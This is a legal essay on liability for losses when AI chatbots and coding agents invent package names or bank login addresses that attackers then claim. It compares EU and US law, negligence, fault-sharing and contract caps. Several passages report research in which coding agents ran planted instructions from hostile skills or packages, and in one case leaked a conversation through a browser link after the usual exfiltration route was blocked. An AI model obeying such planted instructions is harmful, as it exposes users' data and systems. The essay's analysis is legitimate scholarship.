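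Some designs help even after an attacker has registered the name. A developer could run PackMonitor with an old copy of the registry's list. A month-old copy would have blocked the three-week-old package in the package case, but it would also have hidden legitimate new packages for a month. A company can also load its own list of approved packages. For agents, Spira and colleagues found that one assistant, when running on an OpenAI model, read a skill's scripts before using them and sometimes refused, so the hostile code ran in four of ten trials. With the Claude models, it ran every time. Partial confinement of an agent works less well than it sounds. One assistant blocked the ordinary way of sending data out, so the planted instructions made it open the user's browser at the attacker's address with the conversation in the link.

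The developer has an easier remedy in the login case because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits at American banks, publishes a directory with their websites. An attacker can register a domain but can't add it to that directory, so checking login addresses against it would work however long the attacker had owned the domain. Because it would also cost little, this check is the strongest alternative design in any of the three cases.

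The firm in the package case has a harder case to make. An up-to-date existence check wouldn't have protected it, so it would have to argue that the assistant should have checked the package's age or paused before installation. It could also argue that if the developer had filtered invented names from the start, an attacker using the assistant would never have seen this one. The developer would reply that the attacker may have got the name from another company's model. Since current models invent many of the same names, the firm would struggle to prove otherwise.

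### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 rules. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that they place on the market after 8 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May.

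The relevant date for a chatbot will be hard to settle. A service is dated from its first release, so a chatbot from 2024 might stay under the old rules for years. A substantial modification resets that date. Where no product safety rule defines such a modification, the change must alter the product in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and must also create or increase a hazard. A developer could argue that a new model which invents fewer names does neither, while a claimant would say that it is a new product.

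Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, the first state adopted its law around the turn of the year, and the same deadline applies to Northern Ireland. Germany's Bundestag held its first reading of the bill on 4 March, and the law is planned to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). If a state is late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

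#### Product and defect

The EU directive settles much of what American courts are still debating. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, and it treats AI developers as manufacturers. It also covers a free chatbot if a business supplies it. But it does not treat information, such as media files, e-books or mere source code, as a product.

So the mushroom problem remains in Europe. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would compare the login address to the horseradish column. The consumer would answer that the product is the chatbot, that software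 can cause damage by running, and that this software ran badly. This argument is stronger when an agent installs the package itself.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's cybersecurity and how people will foreseeably use it, including lapses of concentration, which would cover a programmer who runs a command without looking up the package. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the notice about mistakes would count for less than it did in *Walters v. OpenAI*. But a product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so the better version of Cursor CLI would be evidence of a defect but not proof.

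Other security law may raise the standard. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Act covers apps and computer programs, and companies have 24 hours to send an early warning, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Whether a tendency to invent names is a vulnerability is open to dispute, and several AI companies' bug bounty programmes have refused to treat it as one. The question will matter more from December 2027, when the Act's main design requirements start to apply, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred.

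A claimant with a plausible case can also demand the developer's relevant evidence, and if the developer withholds it, the court presumes a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability if the most advanced knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but researchers had described hallucinated package names well before 2026.

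A developer that can still update its assistant can't use the defence that the assistant was harmless on release and became dangerous only when an attacker claimed the name. Manufacturers can normally use a defence of this kind, but not for software that remains under their control, and being able to update the assistant counts as control.

#### Whose losses count

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover pure economic loss, privacy violations or discrimination unless they come with one of those kinds of damage. The table applies these limits to the invented cases and some variations on them.

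| Loss | Can the victim recover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer's $8,000 in the login case | Almost certainly not | Money taken from an account is pure economic loss. |
| The firm's $200,000 in the package and agent cases | No | A company isn't a natural person, and the loss is purely economic. |
| Passwords that hostile code copies | No | A leak doesn't destroy data. Data protection law may help instead. |
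| A hobbyist's family photos, deleted by a hostile package | Yes, unless a free backup exists | The data are private, and the cost of restoring them counts. |
| A freelancer's client files, deleted the same way | No | Any professional use of the data rules out a claim. |
| A laptop that the freelancer uses for work and at home, ruined by the package | Yes | Only property that serves work alone falls outside. |
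| Treatment for a depression that a doctor diagnoses after the theft | Possibly | Medically recognised harm to mental health counts as personal injury. |

The directive has odd results, giving a claim to a hobbyist who loses holiday pictures but none to a small firm that loses $200,000. The form of the attack also matters. If hostile code copies the key to a hobbyist's cryptocurrency wallet and the thief spends the coins, the directive gives no claim. If the code instead deletes the only copy of the key, the hobbyist has lost private data and could argue that the value of the coins is a resulting material loss.

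ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies that sell agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

Victims can still rely on other national law, which the directive leaves in place. French law, for instance, generally requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and has no special rule against pure economic loss. A consumer there would lose the benefit of strict liability but could still claim the lost money, which would be much harder in Germany.

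#### Open-source software

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The exclusion protects volunteers who publish packages and, in principle, non-profit bodies that distribute them. A company that builds a free component into its own commercial product is liable for the component's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it isn't. A program supplied free of charge counts as commercial if it collects personal data, unless the data are used only to improve its security, compatibility or interoperability.

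A deployer that builds a coding assistant on a free model is a manufacturer, and it can't avoid liability by blaming the model. The position of the company that released the model is less certain. Supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity when a business does it, and many models described as open have licences that restrict their use, so they may not be open source.

#### The thief and the user under Article 13

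Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The developer in the hobbyist's case therefore couldn't escape liability by blaming the attacker, and its defence would depend entirely on arguing that there was no defect.

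A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user was at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A hobbyist who ignored a specific warning that a package was new and unknown would risk losing some or all of their compensation. A developer can't exclude or cap its liability to the victim in its terms of use, even if the hobbyist agreed to them.

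### The American economic loss rule

American product law reaches much the same result on stolen money under a different rule. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued over turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that a buyer who merely gets a bad bargain has to rely on the contract. Strict liability normally requires injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself, and lost money is recoverable only if it results from that injury or damage.

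Claimants can argue that theft is different because the thief took something that belonged to them, but the Seventh Circuit refused a comparable claim in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018). Hackers had stolen card details from a supermarket chain, and banks that had refunded the cardholders sued the chain for negligence. The court treated the refunds as economic losses. Another appeals court had let a similar claim go forward under New Jersey law in *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland* (2013). Neither case involved a defective product, and courts usually apply the economic loss rule most strictly in product cases.

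An American company can sue over damaged property, so the firm would have a claim if the package had wrecked its machines. A claim for deleted files would be harder, because courts disagree about whether data are property. In 2003 one federal appeals court held, in an insurance dispute involving America Online, that data aren't tangible property. European product liability law lets private individuals claim for deleted data but excludes claims by businesses.

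The rule makes sense for two companies that could have negotiated who bears the risk. The firm in the package case at least had a contract, though a standard one that probably caps the developer's liability. A consumer using a free chatbot never had a chance to negotiate, so the rule does little except leave them with the loss.

### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would change this result for consumers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, but Congress hasn't passed it. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over unsafe designs, missing warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. It defines harm to include financial injury as well as physical injury and property damage.

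Under that definition, the consumer in the login case could claim the $8,000. They would still have to prove a defect, which the published directory of banks' websites would help them do. The firm in the package case would still face the same gap, because the best-tested fix wouldn't have stopped a package that already existed.

The main argument for the bill is that developers can reduce these losses more cheaply than users can, and will do so if they have to pay for them. The main argument against it is that chatbots can cause people to lose money in many ways, from bad tax advice to a wrong train time, and a developer liable for all of them might make its chatbot refuse to discuss money at all. Refusing to give login addresses would do little harm, because consumers can find them on a bank card or statement. A lawmaker who shares this concern could limit recovery of lost money to losses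 from addresses and commands that users act on directly.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026 with one Republican backer, takes a narrower approach to liability. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the agent case, the installation was unintended, but the victim was the developer's own customer, not a third party. The draft would fit better if the hostile package had spread from the firm's computers to its clients'. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

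## The attacker's crime and the user's carelessness as defences

Whichever claim a victim brings, the developer can blame the attacker, who stole the money, and the user, who acted on the answer without checking it. Article 13 of the EU's product directive stops a manufacturer from reducing its liability by blaming the attacker, but the directive rarely covers stolen money. Most victims would have to sue for negligence, where the developer can raise both defences.

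The argument about the attacker makes three claims:

1. A criminal caused the loss.
2. A stranger's deliberate crime normally ends the responsibility of people whose earlier carelessness made it possible.
3. The developer didn't have to guard against this particular crime.

Courts can hold someone liable in negligence for another person's crime, but only under certain conditions. American law students usually doubt at first that anyone should be liable in this way, according to the law review article *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*.

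### When a crime ends earlier responsibility

A loss can have several causes, and the attacker's crime is one of them. To identify others, a court asks whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The consumer in the login case visited the fake page only because the chatbot gave its address, so the chatbot's answer was also a cause. In the package case, the installation command was a cause for the same reason.

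Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a stranger's deliberate crime relieves a careless person of responsibility if the carelessness merely gave the criminal an opportunity, unless the careless person should have realised that somebody might use it. Under section 449, the crime is no defence if its likelihood is one of the dangers that made the conduct careless.

The Restatement illustrates the limit with a hole that somebody carelessly leaves in a pavement. If a passer-by accidentally knocks another pedestrian into it, the person who left the hole is liable. If the passer-by pushes the pedestrian in on purpose, the person who left the hole isn't liable, even if the injuries are identical. Leaving a hole open is careless because people may fall in by accident, and hardly anyone would think of a deliberate push.

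Unlike the hole, a hallucinated name does almost no harm until an attacker claims it. The main reason to call a developer careless for giving out invented installation commands is that somebody may put hostile code under the names. If a jury has found the developer careless for that reason, section 449 leaves little room to argue that the attack was a different kind of danger. The developer would do better to argue that it wasn't careless, because an attack was too unlikely to require more precautions.

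### Keys left in cars

Courts have often applied these rules to cases in which a driver left the keys in the car and a thief then ran somebody over. In *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc* (2019), a taxi driver parked in a high-crime area with the key in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking stole the taxi, hit another car and drove onto the pavement to get away, severely injuring a woman. The jury found that the driver could have foreseen both the theft and an accident, and that his carelessness was a legal cause of her injuries. It also found that the accident fell outside the risk he had created. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that these findings contradicted each other and ordered a new trial.

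The Connecticut Supreme Court still allowed the driver's side to argue, as a defence, that the theft ended his responsibility. In Connecticut a jury can divide damages between careless defendants, but not between a careless defendant and a reckless or deliberate wrongdoer. Without this defence, a slightly careless driver might have to pay for all the harm the thieves caused. Courts need the defence less in states where juries can assign the criminal a share of the blame.

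Ohio's courts have been more lenient with car owners. In *Ross v. Nutt* (1964) and *Pendrey v. Barnes* (1985), the state supreme court held that an owner who leaves the key in the car isn't liable for the thief's driving. The claimant in *Pendrey* produced government statistics showing that stolen cars tend to have accidents, but the court rejected this evidence because accepting it would have made every owner who left a key in a car liable.

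A developer would like a court to treat it as one of these owners, but the Sixth Circuit's *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc.* (2025) shows why a court might not. For years Kia and Hyundai sold cars without immobilisers, devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key. An immobiliser cost about $170 per car, and by 2015, 96% of other makers' cars had one, compared with 26% of Kias and Hyundais. According to the complaints, a thief with little skill could steal one of the cars without immobilisers in under 90 seconds using pliers or a USB cable. Teenagers stole two of them, killing one man and seriously injuring another.

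The trial court applied the Ohio cases on car owners and dismissed the claims. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, revived the claims about the cars' design, with one of the three judges partly dissenting. An owner has to foresee dangers that ordinary people know about, but a manufacturer has to know its product as an expert would, including the research on its dangers. The judges pointed to a federal safety standard from 1968, for which regulators had cited evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars were involved in accidents. They also held that the companies could be liable without foreseeing exactly how the thefts would happen.

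By this standard, the research on hallucinated names counts against a developer in a way it doesn't against a programmer. Researchers have repeatedly measured the problem and reported it to several companies, so even a developer that had never seen the particular name can't rely on what an ordinary person would expect.

The car cases differ from a claim over a hallucinated name in two important ways. The Sixth Circuit was applying an Ohio product liability statute to deaths and injuries, and had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. The claimants could also compare Kia with competitors that had fitted immobilisers since the 1990s. A claimant in the package case has no such comparison, because the best-tested software for keeping invented names out of commands is a research prototype. In a case over a login address, a claimant could point to chatbots that search the web before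 answering.

When a coalition of states settled with Hyundai and Kia, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, argued that car makers could be responsible as well as thieves. He said public safety requires holding criminals accountable, but also corporations whose greed helps them (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). The settlement didn't test that view in court.

### Unsafe buildings and the difference between possible and probable

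The D.C. Circuit's *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp* (1970) is a classic case on when a company has to protect people from strangers. When Sarah Kline moved into a Washington building with about 585 apartments, a doorman guarded the main entrance and an employee watched the lobby. By 1966 the building had no doorman, the lobby desk was often empty and a side door often stayed unlocked all night. Robberies and assaults in the hallways had become more frequent, and Kline had urged the landlord to improve security. An intruder then attacked and robbed her outside her apartment.

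The D.C. Circuit held the landlord liable because the landlord knew about repeated crimes in the hallways and only the landlord could secure them. Another attack in the building was almost certain, and the judges distinguished probable crimes like this from merely possible ones. They thought it would be folly to make people liable for mere possibilities, since a crime is possible almost anywhere.

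Other courts have been more cautious. CALI's teaching text *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* reproduces *Walls v. Oxford Management* (1993), a New Hampshire case in which the judges had to reconcile everyone's duty to take reasonable care with the rule that nobody has a general duty to protect others from crime. They decided that landlords have no general duty to protect tenants from criminals, but may be liable for a known defect that foreseeably increases the risk of attack. This narrower rule fits a developer's situation quite well, because the developer's own system sent the consumer to the thief.

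The developer's best evidence is that people rarely claim hallucinated names. In about six months, people claimed 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study, and Churilov could confirm malware under only one of them. The developer would argue that an attack using any particular name was possible but not probable. The claimant would answer that the D.C. Circuit asked whether somebody in the building was likely to be the next victim, not how likely the intruder was to choose Kline.

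Attackers have far more opportunities across a developer's whole output than with any one name. Spracklen et al. collected 205,474 hallucinated names from 16 models. If attackers put malware under one in 2,282 of them, as in Churilov's data, there would be about 90 hostile packages after six months. The true number is probably lower, because attackers have little reason to claim names that a model rarely produces. The rate is also unreliable because it is based on a single package. Still, a small risk per name can add up to a likely attack on somebody.

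The landlord in *Kline*, however, had a list of crimes against its own tenants, whereas no study has identified a person who lost money through a hallucinated name. In the package case, a court could therefore reasonably decide either way whether the attack was likely enough to require more precautions. The claimant has better evidence in the login case, because threat databases already listed some of the addresses in Unit 42's study as malicious when the models produced them.

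### Claims for money and the theory of negligent enablement

The victims in *Snell*, *Moshi* and *Kline* were all physically injured. Courts are less willing to make one party pay for a stranger's crime when the victim has lost only money. The Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc.* (2025) came close to testing this. Seventeen cities and towns sued Hyundai and Kia for the money they had spent dealing with car thefts. The companies argued that they had no special relationship with the thieves or the cities, and that being able to foresee a crime doesn't by itself create a duty to prevent it.

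New York's courts had never decided that question, so the Ninth Circuit asked the state's highest court. It pointed to *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which the New York judges refused to hold gun makers liable to families of people killed with handguns. The judges worried about the very large number of possible claimants and the long chain of dealers, buyers and thieves between the makers and the victims. They wanted proof that the makers were a direct link in causing the injuries and could realistically have prevented them.

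An AI developer has the same problem with numbers, since it may have hundreds of millions of users. But a chatbot gives the address directly to the user, with no dealer or buyer in between, and the developer can change the chatbot's answers. In both respects, the consumer in the login case is much closer to the developer than the families in *Hamilton* were to the gun makers.

The New York question remains open. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief against the proposed duty, lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025) reports that a divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed the Ohio and Wisconsin cities' claims to continue. The panel's opinion is unpublished, so it carries little weight as precedent.

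The claimant could also compare the developer to somebody who writes a false reference for a dangerous person. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers had recommended a school administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. A student alleged that he had assaulted her at his next school. California's Supreme Court let her sue the employers for misrepresentation even though the alleged crime was the administrator's. A chatbot that tells a consumer that a fake page belongs to the bank also vouches for a criminal, though nobody at the developer knows it. The comparison fails because the consumer's loss is financial, and the court relied on Restatement sections 310 and 311, which cover only physical harm.

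Some scholars want the law to go further. Rustad and Koenig (2005), in *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, proposed a limited duty for internet providers to remove or block continuing wrongs. In another article that year, they proposed a new civil wrong, the negligent enablement of cybercrime, for software companies that leave weaknesses that criminals can exploit. They also applied Learned Hand's test of reasonable precaution to companies that hold sensitive personal data, arguing that these companies use contracts to pass the cost of data theft to their customers and so have too little reason to improve security.

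The argument about incentives fits AI developers well, because a developer pays for the checks it adds, while its users bear the losses when a check is missing. The proposed duty for internet providers fits registries better, because a registry can delete a hostile package that is still harming people. The duty to protect stored data fits neither, since the developer in the login case never held the consumer's banking password.

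Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) reject a general liability for negligent enablement. They argue that courts hold people liable for someone else's later wrong only on certain grounds, which also limit that liability. If they're right, a claimant can't win just by showing that the developer made a theft easier. The claimant should also explain what makes the developer's role special, for instance that it gave a specific answer to a specific person who would obviously act on it.

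The proposals have not changed the general rule. Musser notes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025) that tort law still generally doesn't require software developers to pay for economic losses caused by bad code. Even if the attacker's crime is no defence, the developer in all three invented cases can rely on the rule against recovering pure economic loss.

### What a careful user would have done

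The effect of a user's carelessness depends on the type of claim. A claimant who sues over a careless false statement has to show that relying on it was reasonable. Under section 552A of the Restatement, a claimant who was careless in relying on the statement recovers nothing, though some states reduce the award instead. In an ordinary negligence claim, most states apply comparative fault, which reduces the award by the claimant's share of the blame.

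Differences between state rules can decide a case. The table shows how much of the $8,000 loss the consumer in the login case could recover if the jury divided the fault between the consumer and the developer and gave the attacker none.

| Consumer's share of the fault | Pure comparative fault, as in California | Modified comparative fault, as in most states | Contributory negligence, as in Virginia |
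|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7,200 | $7,200 | Nothing |
| 40% | $4,800 | $4,800 | Nothing |
| 60% | $3,200 | Nothing | Nothing |

Four states and the District of Columbia still generally follow the rule in the last column, under which even slight carelessness defeats the claim.

#### The consumer

In the login case, the consumer could have found the right address on a bank card or statement. But the address the chatbot gave contained the bank's name, and the page looked like the bank's own. The browser's padlock symbol wouldn't have helped, because attackers can easily get the certificate that produces it. A password manager that failed to fill in the saved password would have been a better clue, but many people would assume the manager wasn't working.

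A jury would probably give this consumer a small share of the blame or none. People ask for a login address because they don't already know it, so they have nothing to compare the answer with. The Munich judges also doubted that a company can sell convenience and then expect users to check every link. The consumer would look more careless if the browser had warned that the page was dangerous or the bank's text message had said not to enter the code on any page reached through a link.

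#### The professional programmer

Courts expect more of people doing work they're trained for. The programmer in the package case installed unknown code on a computer that held the firm's banking passwords, and a professional programmer should know that packages can contain malware. Because the programmer was working for the firm, this carelessness counts as the firm's own.

The most common advice is to check that a package exists before installing it. In Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, a programmer tested this advice on four names that Raj and Sahu had given as examples of packages that models invent. On 2 September 2026 all four existed on PyPI:

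| Name | What PyPI had under it | What the programmer probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| pil | A long-dormant package with six releases | pillow |
| faiss | One release, from April 2019 | faiss-cpu |
| tabula | A tool for printing text tables, last updated in 2012 | tabula-py, which extracts tables from PDF files |
| haystack | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | haystack-ai, for building AI applications |

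None of these packages is known to be hostile, but a programmer who checked only whether the name existed would have installed the wrong one every time.

Checking whether a package exists also raises false alarms. Schipper collected the 34 package names that coding agents had tried to install on Schipper's computer in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was Schipper's own unpublished program. An early version of the script also picked up three ordinary English words by mistake, and all three were names of registered packages. This is a tiny sample from one person's machine, but a developer that blames the programmer for not checking whether the package existed faces the objection that the check wouldn't have worked.

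A more useful check is to open the package's page and look at what it does, how old it is and who publishes it. This would have exposed all four of Schipper's examples, since a table printer from 2012 obviously isn't a PDF tool. It can also catch real attacks. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) retells a report by The Register about an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose AI agent recommended a hostile package. Softjourn requires staff to check every package an AI recommends. The engineer found that the repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install the package.

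The firm in the package case had no rule like Softjourn's, or its programmer ignored it. The developer could cite Softjourn's rule as evidence of what careful companies do, although one company's rule doesn't prove a general custom. Checking the package would have taken a minute and shown that it was three weeks old. An experienced attacker could have prepared a longer history and good documentation, but this one apparently didn't. A jury could reasonably blame the firm for a substantial part of the loss.

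That still might not end the developer's responsibility. *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002) explains that the law is also meant to encourage people to recognise and neutralise mistakes made earlier by others. If the programmer had seen a specific warning that the package was probably hostile and installed it anyway, a court might put the whole loss on the firm. Failing to look is a weaker reason to excuse the developer, who knew that many users don't look.

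### What the terms of use change

AI developers try to settle these questions in advance through contracts. In the terms it introduced for American consumers in December 2024, OpenAI requires users to evaluate answers for accuracy and tells them not to rely on an answer as their only source of truth. It limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic tells users to confirm answers independently and limits its liability to the greater of $100 or six months' payments. Google's 2024 American terms set the limit at the greater of $200 or 12 months' payments.

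If such a limit applied in the login case, a consumer using OpenAI's free service could recover at most $100 of the $8,000. A firm that paid $30 a month for each of five programmers, or $1,800 a year, could recover less than 1% of its $200,000 if its contract limited the developer's liability to one year's payments.

American courts usually enforce contractual limits on liability if the user clearly accepted them. They're less likely to if the only sign of the terms was a link at the bottom of the page, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). That could matter for people who use a chatbot without creating an account. Courts can also refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, and many states don't let a company limit its liability for gross negligence or deliberate harm. In 2025, California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that a contract can't cap damages for wilful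 injury. An ordinary hallucinated name wouldn't meet that standard. A developer that kept giving out a false bank address after several reports about it would be at more risk of losing its cap.

OpenAI's American terms also send most disputes to private arbitration, but they allow individual claims in small-claims courts. For an $8,000 claim, a small-claims court may suit the consumer better than an ordinary lawsuit. California's small-claims courts, for example, hear individuals' claims of up to $12,500.

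European consumers have stronger protection. Under a 1993 EU directive, unfair standard terms don't bind them, and a term may be unfair if it inappropriately limits a consumer's rights when a business performs a contract badly. A 2019 directive gives consumers remedies for faulty digital services, and a contract can't take those remedies away. It also covers some free services if the consumer provides personal data in exchange, but it leaves compensation for losses to national law. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality and forbids businesses to exclude that duty, but the rule mostly doesn't cover free services.

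A $100 liability limit would probably not protect the developer from a European consumer with a valid claim. But even without the limit, a German consumer might have no right to recover money lost by following free advice. The firm in the package case has less protection because these consumer rules don't apply to businesses. Business customers in England can still challenge an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977.

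If a limit on liability fails, the warnings in the terms can still count as evidence that the user was careless. How much they count will depend on the facts. Porter Wright (2025), a law firm, reports an Ohio appeal over the drowning of a boat passenger. The court held that whether the people on board had read and followed the warnings in the manual was a question of comparative fault for the jury and didn't settle the case. A sentence in a long contract that few users read should count for less than a warning next to the installation command that names the package and explains the danger.

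### When nobody read the name

In the agent case no person saw the name, so the question of whether anyone reasonably relied on it doesn't arise. A court would have to compare the conduct of the programmer who let the agent install packages without asking, the firm that employed the programmer, and the company that made the agent.

The developer would blame the programmer for switching off the confirmation setting, but that caused the loss only if confirmation would have prevented it. The name looked plausible, and the programmer in the package case ran the same kind of command without looking it up. People who get many confirmation requests a day may approve them all out of habit. If the programmer would have approved this one too, switching off the setting did not cause the loss.

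The firm faces the same problem if it argues that the developer should have made confirmation compulsory. Its better argument is that the agent should have held back such a new package, because doing so wouldn't have required anyone to recognise a false name.

The programmer was still careless to switch off confirmation if the agent had clearly warned that it might install unknown code. But the developer had made confirmation optional and knew that customers used the agent unattended. The Sixth Circuit's distinction between a car owner and a car maker is useful here. The programmer has to know what competent programmers know about agents, whereas the developer has to know what its own tests and published research show about how agents fail.

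Spira and colleagues found that six coding assistants downloaded a false project in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts, depending on the assistant and model. After downloading it, they carried out its planted instructions in 35 to 100% of cases. The user had asked only for a well-known project, so could hardly have prevented either mistake while the agent was working.

The firm had more control over how much an attack could cost. It let an agent install packages unattended on a computer with access to its banking passwords. It could have run the agent in an isolated environment, or given it a list of approved packages, as Churchill recommends. It could also have required a second employee to approve large payments. Letting one set of passwords authorise a $200,000 transfer was a risk even without AI. A jury might therefore blame the developer for most of the break-in and the firm for much of the size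 of the loss.

A company that builds an agent on another company's model can't stop the model from inventing package names, but it decides whether the agent looks a name up, how old a package must be before the agent installs it, and what the agent can access. The model's supplier can reduce the number of invented names but may not know what permissions the agent has. The agent's maker is therefore usually the more natural defendant when the agent installs an attacker's package without supervision, unless the supplier promised that its model would choose packages safely or hid a failure that the maker couldn't have found by testing.

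## Ways to split the loss

If the attacker's crime doesn't excuse a careless developer, a court still has to decide how much the developer pays. That depends mostly on who bears the attacker's share of the loss when nobody can find the attacker.

### The missing attacker's share

Suppose the consumer in the login case sues the developer and overcomes the rule against recovering pure economic loss. Suppose also that the jury puts 60% of the fault on the attacker, 25% on the developer and 15% on the consumer. American states have three main ways of converting these shares into damages.

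Under joint and several liability, the consumer can collect the whole award from any one wrongdoer. The consumer's 15% share of the fault is deducted from the $8,000 loss, so the developer pays $6,800 and can then try to recover the attacker's part from the attacker. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share, so the developer pays $2,000 and the consumer is left $6,000 short. Some courts leave deliberate criminals out when dividing fault, so the jury compares only the developer and the consumer. Their fault is split 25 to 15, so the developer pays five eighths of the loss, or $5,000.

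The results differ more if the jury assigns more of the fault to the attacker. In the last column of the table, the attacker's share rises to 90%, while the ratio of the developer's fault to the consumer's stays the same.

| Rule | Developer pays if the attacker's share is 60% | Developer pays if the attacker's share is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $6,800 | $7,700 |
| Several liability | $2,000 | $500 |
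| Attacker left out of the count | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Under several liability, the developer pays less as the jury assigns more fault to the thief, although the thief was the danger the developer should have guarded against. The American Law Institute's 2000 restatement on apportionment avoids this. Under its rule, a person who is liable for failing to protect somebody from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong also has to pay the wrongdoer's share. The developer would object that $6,800 is a lot to pay for a quarter of the fault, and that victims will sue whichever defendant is richest. Objections like these led most states to abolish or limit joint and several liability from the 1980s onwards.

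States differ widely. California kept joint and several liability for financial losses, so the developer there would owe $6,800. Florida has abolished joint and several liability, but in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which concerned a shooting in a Walmart car park, its supreme court excluded the gunman when dividing fault. Arizona lets juries assign a share of fault to the criminal. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998), the jury put only 25% of the blame for a murder on the killer and 75% on the city, whose emergency operator had mishandled the victim's call. A developer therefore can't assume that a jury will put nearly all the blame on the thief.

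### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

These rules give little guidance on which careless party ought to pay. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, offered an influential answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. On this view, the loss should fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, because that party will then take every precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

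Learned Hand's test requires a court to work out whether a particular precaution was worthwhile. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that the court should ask only who was in the best position to make that calculation and act on it, and that this party should bear the loss even if it was careful.

| Party | What it can do | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Block names that several models keep inventing | Little for a short list, but staff must review requests from real projects | Names that nobody has reported |
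| Developer | Filter known inventions, and check login addresses against official lists | A few hundred dollars for a round of testing, and slightly slower answers | Rare names, packages an attacker already owns, and downloaded copies of its models |
| Deployer | Refuse very new packages, use approved lists, and limit what an agent can reach | Engineering time, and delays for users who need a new package | Attackers who wait, and people who use the developer's own app |
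| Brand owner | Buy the addresses that models repeat most, and watch for others | About $10 a year per address, and staff time | Addresses it hasn't thought of, and names that contain no brand |
| User | Look at a bank card or the package's page | About a minute each time | Good forgeries, and anything an agent does unseen |

The test favours the consumer in the login case. If a million people each spent a minute checking, they would spend almost 16,700 hours in total, whereas the developer would need to build only one lookup against the official directory of banks to cover all of them.

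The package case is closer, and Calabresi's test doesn't clearly assign the loss to either party. The developer could have built an age check into the assistant, but the firm's programmer could have looked up the package's age in a minute, and only the firm knew that the computer held its banking passwords. In the agent case, the test puts the loss on whoever made the agent, because a minimum package age is a single setting and the user never sees the package's name.

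A court needs reliable figures to compare precautions by cost, but the figures on hallucinated names come from small models, short trials and a few companies with products to sell. The approach could also be unfair. The bank could have bought the false address for $10, so a court that looked only at cost might make it pay for another company's error. Most people would want liability to have some connection to wrongdoing, and negligence law requires one.

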